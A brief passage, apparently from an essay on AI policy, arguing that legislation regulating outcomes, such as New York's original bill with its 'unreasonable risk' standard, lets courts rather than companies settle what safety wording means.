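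Legislators could instead regulate the result, as New York's original bill would have done. The bill's "unreasonable risk" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimised" in a company's framework, but a court would decide what it means, and that decision would bind the company. A company is the first to interpret its own framework and often has the final say, and it can change the wording if it is losing a dispute over the meaning.
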